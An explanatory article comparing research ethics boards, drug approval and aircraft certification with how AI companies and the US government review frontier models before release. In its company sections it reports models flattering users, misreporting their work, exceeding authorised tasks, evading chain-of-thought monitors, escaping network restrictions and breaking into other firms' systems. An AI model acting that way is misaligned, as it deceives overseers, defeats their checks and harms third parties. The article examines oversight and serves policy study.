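# Institutional review and approval before advanced AI systems are deployed

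## What is a deployment review, and which institutions is it modelled on?

A deployment review is a structured examination of an AI system before deployment, to judge whether it should be used and on what conditions. Deployment includes public launch, limited release to chosen customers, and internal deployment, in which the company that built a model uses it for its own work, whether or not it later releases the model to others. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A review may be voluntary and non-binding. If the law forbids deployment until the reviewing body permits it, the arrangement is called an approval regime.

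Deployment review is modelled on institutions older than AI. Hospital and university committees must approve experiments on people before they start. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs. People who want something similar for AI tend to name one of these institutions, most often in the phrase "an FDA for AI". *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the policy research group AI Now Institute, collects several such proposals. In one, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI efforts. The collection also includes two critics, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who called the idea a recipe for stagnation.

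### Looking, advising and blocking

A reviewer may have the power to inspect a system, advise on it, or block its deployment. People often use the word "oversight" without distinguishing between these powers.

A reviewer with the power to look has access to the system. For AI, this usually means pre-deployment evaluation, in which the reviewer tests a model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. An outside tester with good access may find that a model gives real help with a dangerous task, and the developer may still release it. A reviewer with the power to advise can add a recommendation, which may embarrass a developer who ignores it, but the developer still makes the decision unless the reviewer can block deployment.

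US law on research with human subjects includes all three powers. Under the current text of *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, a review board may send a third party to observe a study, invite outside experts to help it without voting, and block the study by disapproving it. Officials of the university or hospital may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has not approved.

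Anyone who can block a deployment needs a test for when to do so. One is a benefit-risk assessment, a judgement that compares expected benefits with expected harms and considers the uncertainty in both. Another is a risk threshold, a level of capability or risk at which the developer must add safeguards or stop, whatever the benefits. Research boards and drug regulators use benefit-risk assessments, while aircraft certification is much closer to a risk threshold.

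### The research ethics board

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Outside the United States, it is usually called a research ethics committee. The American boards take their principles from *The Belmont Report*, written by a national commission under a 1974 statute and issued by the US health department in 1979. *The Belmont Report* cites abuses such as the experiments in Nazi concentration camps and the Tuskegee study, in which researchers kept effective treatment from rural Black men with syphilis to avoid interrupting their observations.

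The report rests on three principles, and each leads to a practical requirement:

- Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those whose ability to do so is limited. The requirement of informed consent follows from it.
- Beneficence is an obligation to do no harm, and to maximise possible benefits while minimising possible harms. Investigators and boards meet it by assessing risks and benefits.
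- Justice concerns who receives the benefits of research and who bears its burdens, and it governs the selection of subjects.

The commissioners' example of injustice was the nineteenth-century hospital, where poor ward patients served as research subjects and private patients got most of the improved care. In AI deployment, the counterparts of the ward patients are risk-bearers, people exposed to possible harm from a system whether or not they use it. The counterparts of the private patients are beneficiaries, who include users, the developer and its investors. Bystanders are risk-bearers who neither use the system nor agreed to the exposure. Research ethics offers little guidance on bystanders because the people at risk in a typical study are its participants.

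Federal agencies turned these principles into a regulation, the Common Rule. It requires a board of at least five members. At least one member must have mainly scientific concerns, at least one must have mainly nonscientific concerns, and at least one must have no tie to the institution, either personally or through close family. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may not take part in reviewing it, except to answer the board's questions. A majority of the members present must vote for a study to approve it. If the board rejects a study, it must give the investigator written reasons and a chance to respond.

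Section 46.111 of the rule sets the criteria for approval. Selection of subjects must be equitable. Investigators must seek and document consent, monitor the data for safety where appropriate, and protect privacy. Two of the criteria deal with risk directly, and they work in sequence:

1. The investigator must minimise risks to subjects, by using sound research design and avoiding unnecessary exposure. A study of great value still fails if a safer design would yield the same knowledge.
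2. The risks that remain must be reasonable in relation to the anticipated benefits to subjects, if any, and to the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce.

The words "if any" mean that the value of the knowledge to other people can justify the risk to a healthy volunteer who may gain nothing. Consent is a large part of what makes that tolerable. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) requires the investigator to describe the reasonably foreseeable risks and tell subjects that they may leave at any time without penalty, though a board may waive consent in some circumstances.

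The Belmont Report asks reviewers to judge risks and benefits systematically, making explicit how they estimated each risk and considering the alternatives. It acknowledges that the "balance" and "favorable ratio" of the two are metaphors, and that quantitative techniques will rarely be available.

Boards can also revoke their approval. They re-examine the riskier studies at least once a year, and they may suspend or end any study that has led to unexpected serious harm.

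### Where the research model stops

Could a board of this kind simply review AI releases? Two provisions of the Common Rule stand in the way.

The more basic one is the definition of research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company that releases a chatbot to a hundred million people will learn a great deal from it, but the release normally falls outside the definition because its purpose is to sell a service. The number of people exposed makes no difference. A university psychologist who shows the same chatbot to forty students in order to publish a finding will usually have to go to the board first.

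The rule also covers only research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, so a study that a company funds itself may fall outside it, even if it is clearly research. The rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information, which excludes someone who loses money to a fraudster using a capable model.

The Belmont Report draws the same boundary for medicine. It separates research from practice, which it defines as interventions designed solely to enhance the well-being of a particular patient and with a reasonable expectation of success. Novelty alone does not turn practice into research, though the report recommends formal study of radically new procedures at an early stage. A commercial AI release fits neither category well, because the company is not conducting an inquiry and does not act solely for the good of each user, as a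 doctor should for a patient. In a footnote, the report declines to make policy on "social experimentation" and leaves the problem to a successor body. The footnote was not written with software in mind, but a mass release of an unfamiliar technology looks more like social experimentation than like anything the report does cover.

The people who run these boards seem to accept the limit. The federal Office for Human Research Protections held a workshop on AI and published the proceedings as *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024). Jessica Vitak of the University of Maryland, who moderated a panel there, assumed that AI applications generally fall outside the definition of human subjects research, even where they could harm people. Iris Jenkins of Virginia Tech gave the example of a team that trains an algorithm on old, de-identified records to predict how much people eat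 in front of the television, and said the team could argue that its work involves no human subjects. These panel remarks have no legal force, but nobody in the published discussion claimed that boards already had authority over AI products, and one speaker worried about "mission creep" for boards with too much to do.

Review boards can widen their scope slightly. In August 2025, the University of Washington issued guidance that reinterpreted "human subject" so that its board would review some AI studies using de-identified data, because AI makes it easier to identify the people in the data. Theguidance also includes a stage called "Deployment", which means using a tested system within a study to confirm that it is safe and works. A separate hospital policy governs AI in ordinary care.

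If a project does count as research, the second provision applies. Under section 46.111(a)(2), the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. For example, if fifty biologists try out a model that helps to plan experiments, the board weighs the risks to the fifty, such as a breach of their privacy. On a plain reading, it leaves aside the risk that the published results will later help someone make a pathogen. The FDA's own rule for boards, which FindLaw reproduces, contains the same exclusion.

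The exclusion is lopsided because a board counts the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour but disregards the harm that people may later do with it. There is a decent argument for this, since a five-person hospital committee is badly placed to forecast the social effects of a discovery, and a board free to try could veto research because it disliked the politics of the likely results. The Belmont Report gives responsibility for longer-term effects to "members of the larger society" rather than to any particular committee.

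That exclusion is a serious drawback for AI, because much of what worries people about frontier models is later misuse and effects on non-users, which research boards are instructed to leave out. *Institutional Review Board Approval*, by Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, part of an online textbook on clinical trials, notes that AI can harm communities as well as individuals, and that the exclusion may keep boards from considering such harm. It also acknowledges that boards interpret the clause differently. It suggests that investigators could describe the risks to society in advance, identify the groups most likely to suffer, and commit to measures against those risks. That would be useful, but it would not change what the board can veto.

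### Drug approval

Drug regulation is a closer model for deployment review than research boards are, because the FDA decides whether a company can sell a product. Research boards still protect the participants in each drug trial, while the FDA acts for the patients who may take the drug afterwards.

The company does the work and carries the burden of proof. After laboratory and animal tests it asks the FDA for leave to begin trials in people, which conventionally run in four phases:

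- In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what the body does with it and what doses people can tolerate.
- In phase 2, up to several hundred patients with the disease take it. Researchers look for early signs that it works and for common side effects.
- Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients, usually in randomised comparisons with a placebo or an existing treatment. These trials supply most of the evidence for approval.
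- Phase 4 comes after approval, when the company studies the drug in ordinary use.

Between phases 3 and 4, the company submits its data and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug. The agency refuses unless the company has shown that the drug is safe for its intended use and provided substantial evidence that it works. The FDA does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous, so ambiguous results count against the company. Under ordinary product liability, by contrast, an injured person has to show that the product caused the injury.

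Staged release resembles the way clinical trials expand to larger groups of patients. A developer deploys a system to successively larger groups and uses the evidence from each stage to decide whether to begin the next. The resemblance holds only if someone can stop the process, so a company that moves from a thousand testers to the general public on a date fixed in advance is only following a rollout schedule.

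AI Now also drew a lesson from the FDA's practice of judging safety and efficacy together, whereas AI policy has concentrated on harm and largely assumed the benefits. If some harm is unavoidable, a reviewer needs evidence of a system's benefits to judge whether they justify the harm. Requiring this evidence also produces knowledge. According to AI Now, people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

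AI Now argues that a regulator is strongest just before a product enters the market, when the company most wants the approval that only the regulator can give, and that the FDA's ability to act falls sharply afterwards. The FDA can still use post-market surveillance, the systematic collection of evidence on harm after a product is in use, to detect side effects too rare for any trial to catch. A regulator can also grant conditional approval, which allows a product onto the market on incomplete evidence but requires more evidence later and lets the regulator withdraw permission. The FDA's accelerated approval for serious diseases works this way.

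The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, and the trials test that use. A frontier model has no single stated use. This seems to be the most serious difficulty in comparing deployment review to drug approval, and more trials would not remove it. For this reason, AI Now thinks that drug-style review fits particular applications best, and that listing all possible harms of the underlying general model in advance may be intractable.

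### Aircraft type certification

Aviation regulators review a new airliner against safety standards, without considering whether it is needed. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, and the FAA settles which airworthiness standards the design must meet. If a feature is so new that no adequate standard exists, the agency writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then demonstrates compliance through analysis, ground tests and flight tests. Some standards amount to risk thresholds. For large airliners, a system failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be extremely improbable, which FAA guidance puts at roughly one in a billion per flight hour. The agency weighs costs and benefits earlier, when it writes the standards, and does not relax them for a popular aeroplane.

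A type certificate covers an aircraft's design. Separate approvals cover the factory's ability to reproduce that design and the condition of each aircraft it produces. A manufacturer needs approval to change the design, and a sufficiently extensive change requires a new type certificate. An AI regime would need a similar rule, since developers change models and the software around them far more often than manufacturers change aircraft designs.

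US law lets the FAA delegate some of its checks, and engineers employed by the manufacturer make many of the findings of compliance on the agency's behalf. The FAA relies on them because the people who understand a new flight-control system best are mostly the people building it. This creates an obvious conflict of interest, and how well the arrangement has worked is disputed. AI reviewers would also face a shortage of outside expertise, probably a worse one.

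After certification, the manufacturer must report certain failures and defects, and the FAA can issue airworthiness directives that require owners to inspect, repair or stop flying their aircraft. The FAA sets safety standards partly to protect people on the ground, who never agreed to the risk.

| | Research ethics board | Drug approval | Aircraft type certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of review | A proposed study | A drug for a stated use | A design, and later changes to it |
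| People protected | The study's subjects | Future patients; boards protect trial participants | Passengers, crew and people on the ground |
| Does the reviewer weigh benefit? | Yes: benefit to subjects and the value of the knowledge | Yes: efficacy against harm | No: the design must meet safety standards |
| Must those exposed consent? | Yes, unless the board waives it | Yes in trials; afterwards patients choose with a prescriber | No |
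| After approval | Periodic review of riskier studies; the board may suspend | Phase 4 studies, surveillance, possible withdrawal | Defect reports, mandatory repairs, grounding |

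## Who inside the companies decides that a model can be released?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, executives decide whether to release a model. Safety staff test it, committees advise, and the company publishes some of the findings. None of the three has an equivalent of a hospital's research ethics board, which managers may not overrule when it rejects a study.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's main rules are voluntary. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capabilities that could cause severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The capabilities are helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and "self-improvement", which means automating AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse,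 for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended networks. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented danger, which in cybersecurity could mean finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human direction.

The decision goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI's staff test the model against the thresholds, during development and before deployment, and report what it can do.
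2. If the model reaches High, staff write a second report on its safeguards, which must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. At Critical, the safeguards must also cover development.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reviews both reports, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy.
4. OpenAI's leadership, which by default means the chief executive, accepts or rejects the recommendation.
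5. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The committee that studies the evidence can therefore only advise, and the executive responsible for the business decides. The board can reverse his decisions, but only those it hears about. When OpenAI introduced this version, it promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release, but that promise does not clearly cover models the company uses only internally.

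*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it argues that the framework is a weak commitment because OpenAI never specifies how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

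When a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI's toughest rule requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach that threshold, in cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model the same month with stronger safeguards. This is consistent with the rule as written because OpenAI itself specifies the standard that ends the halt, whereas a drug company does not write the approval standard for a drug it has already made. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the framework by then, because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

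In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI has since added reviews earlier in a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research in sealed environments, internal deployment, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear which ones it reviews.

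OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets Californian and European law. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and to record why it accepted the risk of any model it does deploy. OpenAI has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, which rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold. But OpenAI itself still judges whether that burden has been met. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its specialist preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team remains.

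### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions required the company to pause or delay training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safety controls could handle. Version 3, released in February 2026, dropped that requirement, as Firstpost reported. Anthropic now uses its judgement to decide whether to pause, and considers whether it has a significant lead over its competitors.

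Under the previous version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether safeguards were sufficient. They reported their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that can appoint directors and whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Version 3 kept the decision inside the company.

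Anthropic now relies more on disclosure. It publishes periodic Risk Reports on the dangers its models pose and the measures against them, and these can cover models that are never offered to customers. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had an internal model, apparently more powerful than its best Mythos model, that it did not plan to release.

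It is unclear how far a report like this can be trusted, because the company is assessing itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz values the reports because they often contain things that embarrass the companies. But he doubts that any reporting requirement could be written so that a less willing company couldn't game it. He also points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California's law that is separate from its own policy, which suggests to him that a company will file one version with the regulator and use another in practice.

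Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, defines Critical Capability Levels at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The company runs early-warning tests to see whether a model is close to one. If a model reaches a level, staff must prepare a safety case, and a governance body within the company must find the case adequate before external launch. Google extended these reviews to some large internal deployments because a model capable of advanced AI research could do damage before its external release. An earlier version of the framework named bodies that might review such a model, including two internal ones, DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council.

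Google publishes model cards that summarise tests and safeguards, but sometimes only after people can already use the model. It released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later.

### Approvals that failed

OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran the Deployment Safety Board, an early committee that was supposed to review new models for major risks before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval.

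Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, revealed this to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It then confirmed that they had, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand, though the board approved them later. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users.

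The journalist Keach Hagey reports in her 2025 book *The Optimist* that nobody told OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had skipped the safety board's approval, and that one of them heard of it from an employee in a hallway. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. The safety board had a mandate to approve releases, but it had no way of noticing when a release went ahead without its approval, and there was apparently no penalty for bypassing it.

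In April 2025, OpenAI followed its procedure and still released a bad update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed poor ideas and encouraged angry or impulsive feelings. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI, its engineers had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well on the standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so nobody had measured what concerned them. Those in charge relied on the favourable test and trial results and released the model, which they later called the wrong decision.

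The Preparedness Framework would not have helped, because it covers severe harms and not flattery. OpenAI later promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative. The episode also shows that user satisfaction is a flawed measure of benefit, since users were rewarding flattery that was bad for them.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out the rules for staff and contractors on what the company's chatbots could acceptably say. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist. It permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. It also allowed a chatbot to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to produce false medical information under some conditions. Meta confirmed that the document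 was genuine, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed the passages on children after Reuters asked about them.

A larger committee would not obviously fix this. Several departments looked at the text, yet any outsider would have quickly objected to it. Meta's process seems to have had no outside member, which every research ethics board must have.

### Decisions to hold a model back

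OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

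So internal review can stop a flagship product shortly before launch. This was a fairly easy test of the system, though, because these problems were also defects in the product. Businesses don't want an AI agent that handles their accounts to exceed its instructions and misreport its work. A harder test is a model that customers love but that endangers other people, or one that harms customers in ways they enjoy. OpenAI released GPT-4o, which was a mild case of the second kind.

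On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI's system card, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers.

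OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work. The card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so the new model may well be an improvement on GPT-6.1. But OpenAI has not published its standard for release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved enough to meet the standard or OpenAI lowered it. OpenAI deserves credit for the card's candour, but readers learn what the company decided to accept only when they can no longer influence the decision.

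Anthropic has shown restraint mostly in training its models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, after incidents that summer, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further delay. The company moved its next frontier model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision, and that Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often a few months apart. The announcement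 came eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Having already raised the money may have made the delay easier, but Anthropic now also had public shareholders who might be disappointed.

This is better evidence of restraint than the GPT-6.1 case, because Anthropic accepted a delay that no product defect explains. But it did so nine months after removing the rule that could have required a delay, and it can reverse this choice in the same way. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Nobody else can enforce that promise, because it depends on his own future beliefs.

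### Embedded evaluators

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before release and report on how it behaved. Embedded evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months, with access to its systems and some of its staff. Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to hosting such evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment with "employee-like access". OpenAI also cites its commitments under a voluntary White House accord.

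Anthropic has gone further in practice by giving METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, access to its internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and system access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted content. METR had less access in 2025, when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews that the company supplied.

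Other evaluators at Anthropic get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Another evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays directly for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That standard seems right, and Accenture plainly does not meet it.

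OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's monitoring would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. This is narrower than the broad survey that METR had proposed.
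- Transluce has about six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to freely. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators have access to Slack, where staff talk to one another. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

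Under the publication terms, OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of security, feasibility or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it for being unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said publicly that this makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants hidden. Mowshowitz, who includes their statements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

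The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced do not give evaluators the power to stop a release. Evaluators can examine the systems, and some can publish their findings, which puts pressure on a company that cares about its reputation. Transluce would come closest to the release decision in its second assessment, intended for early 2027, when it would receive information on how test results inform such decisions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it signed the four agreements, too soon for any of the new assessments to have influenced the release.

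### Inside knowledge and self-interest

The first argument for internal review is that a company's staff know its model best. OpenAI's staff could find the faults in GPT-6.1 because they had access to the model before anyone else, as well as to its training records and the engineers who built it. They can also act quickly. On 20 September, a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company has since built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of its November post. An outside agency could hardly act that fast, since evaluators needed two months after Altman's pledge just to get a signed agreement.

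These are good reasons for companies to do the testing and control emergency shutdowns, but weaker reasons to let the same company decide on a launch. A release can wait a few weeks, whereas a runaway training process has to be stopped immediately. Drug companies also know their own drugs best, but they do not approve them for sale.

The objection is that the person who decides also profits. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, raises it in a lawsuit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the suit alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control" at OpenAI and a culture that puts growth before safety. The shelving of GPT-6.1 counts somewhat against the simplest version of these allegations. Profit probably influences release decisions in subtler ways than a boss overruling a worried scientist. With GPT-4o, there were measurements of commercial success but none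 of the problem people were worried about. Amodei, who runs one of these companies and wants regulators to have the power to block releases, writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Companies also control most of what outsiders learn about their reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their own delays, but a former employee revealed the test in India, and Reuters obtained Meta's rules. Google did not disclose that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test until the *Wall Street Journal* asked, some four months after the event. GPT-4o is an exception, but its flattery was visible to anyone who used ChatGPT. The known cases are a poor guide to how often internal review works, because outsiders would not learn of a launch that went ahead over a tester's objection and caused no visible trouble.

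## How does the United States government review models before release?

The US government reviews frontier models before release only if their developers agree. In June 2026 it also used export-control law to force two newly launched models off the market. Officials put this arrangement together in a few months and have published little of it.

### From voluntary testing to an executive order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, tests models that companies volunteer. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, adding to existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI could examine a model and publish its findings, but it could not stop a release. *The White House Wants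 to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that CAISI mostly studied security risks and described itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, an odd role for an independent evaluator.

Anthropic's Mythos model increased the pressure for a more formal government review process. Anthropic revealed the model in April but withheld it from the public because it considered the model dangerously good at finding software flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026), the *New York Times* then reported that the White House was considering an executive order on government review. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but not the power to block their release. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, spoke that month of models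 being "proven safe" before release, as drugs are.

A president cannot create an FDA for AI by executive order. The FDA can refuse a drug because Congress gave it that power. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that an executive order can impose new licensing only by enforcing powers that a statute already grants. Congress had passed no law requiring companies to submit AI models for review.

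Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, compared that draft with the order Trump signed on 2 June. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some people in industry wanted 14, and the final order allows 30. Little else changed, and BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had prevailed on timing but lost the larger dispute.

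Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the signed order. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also welcomed it but complained that the administration was rebuilding something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year". Trump had rescinded Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

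Section 3 of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes this process:

1. Government agencies develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides after consulting other officials.
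3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who receive the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

In the text, the 30 days come before the date the developer plans to release the model to the trusted partners. Press reports usually describe them as coming before public release, but the public may have to wait longer.

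Section 3 doesn't require anyone to find the model safe or recommend for or against release when the 30 days are over. The process seems designed to give defenders a head start, because agencies learn what a model can break into and trusted partners can repair their own systems before criminals get hold of it. Another part of the order directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Giving defenders a head start is a sensible aim, but it doesn't settle whether a company should deploy the model at all.

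The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That sentence limits only section 3, not the powers officials hold under other laws, as Anthropic learned ten days later. Section 5 says the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court if a review ran past 30 days.

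The government says it chose a voluntary scheme because the United States leads in AI through its industry's talent and the government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Under the order, the government works with companies to achieve security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the weaknesses of this approach. Major developers might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might not be enough to find the risks. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about many models would also tempt attackers.

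In practice, the largest American companies have good reason to take part. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". American firms that hope for federal contracts would be reluctant to refuse, but Chinese developers don't have this motive to take part.

Unlike the FDA, which does not use the drugs it reviews, the agencies that review AI models also have an interest in using them. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry so that their staff could use the most advanced models. According to Tom's Hardware, the White House was also evaluating whether frontier models could give the Pentagon and intelligence agencies new offensive tools. An NSA official who finds that a model is unusually good at breaking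 into networks therefore has reason to want to use it as well as to warn people about it.

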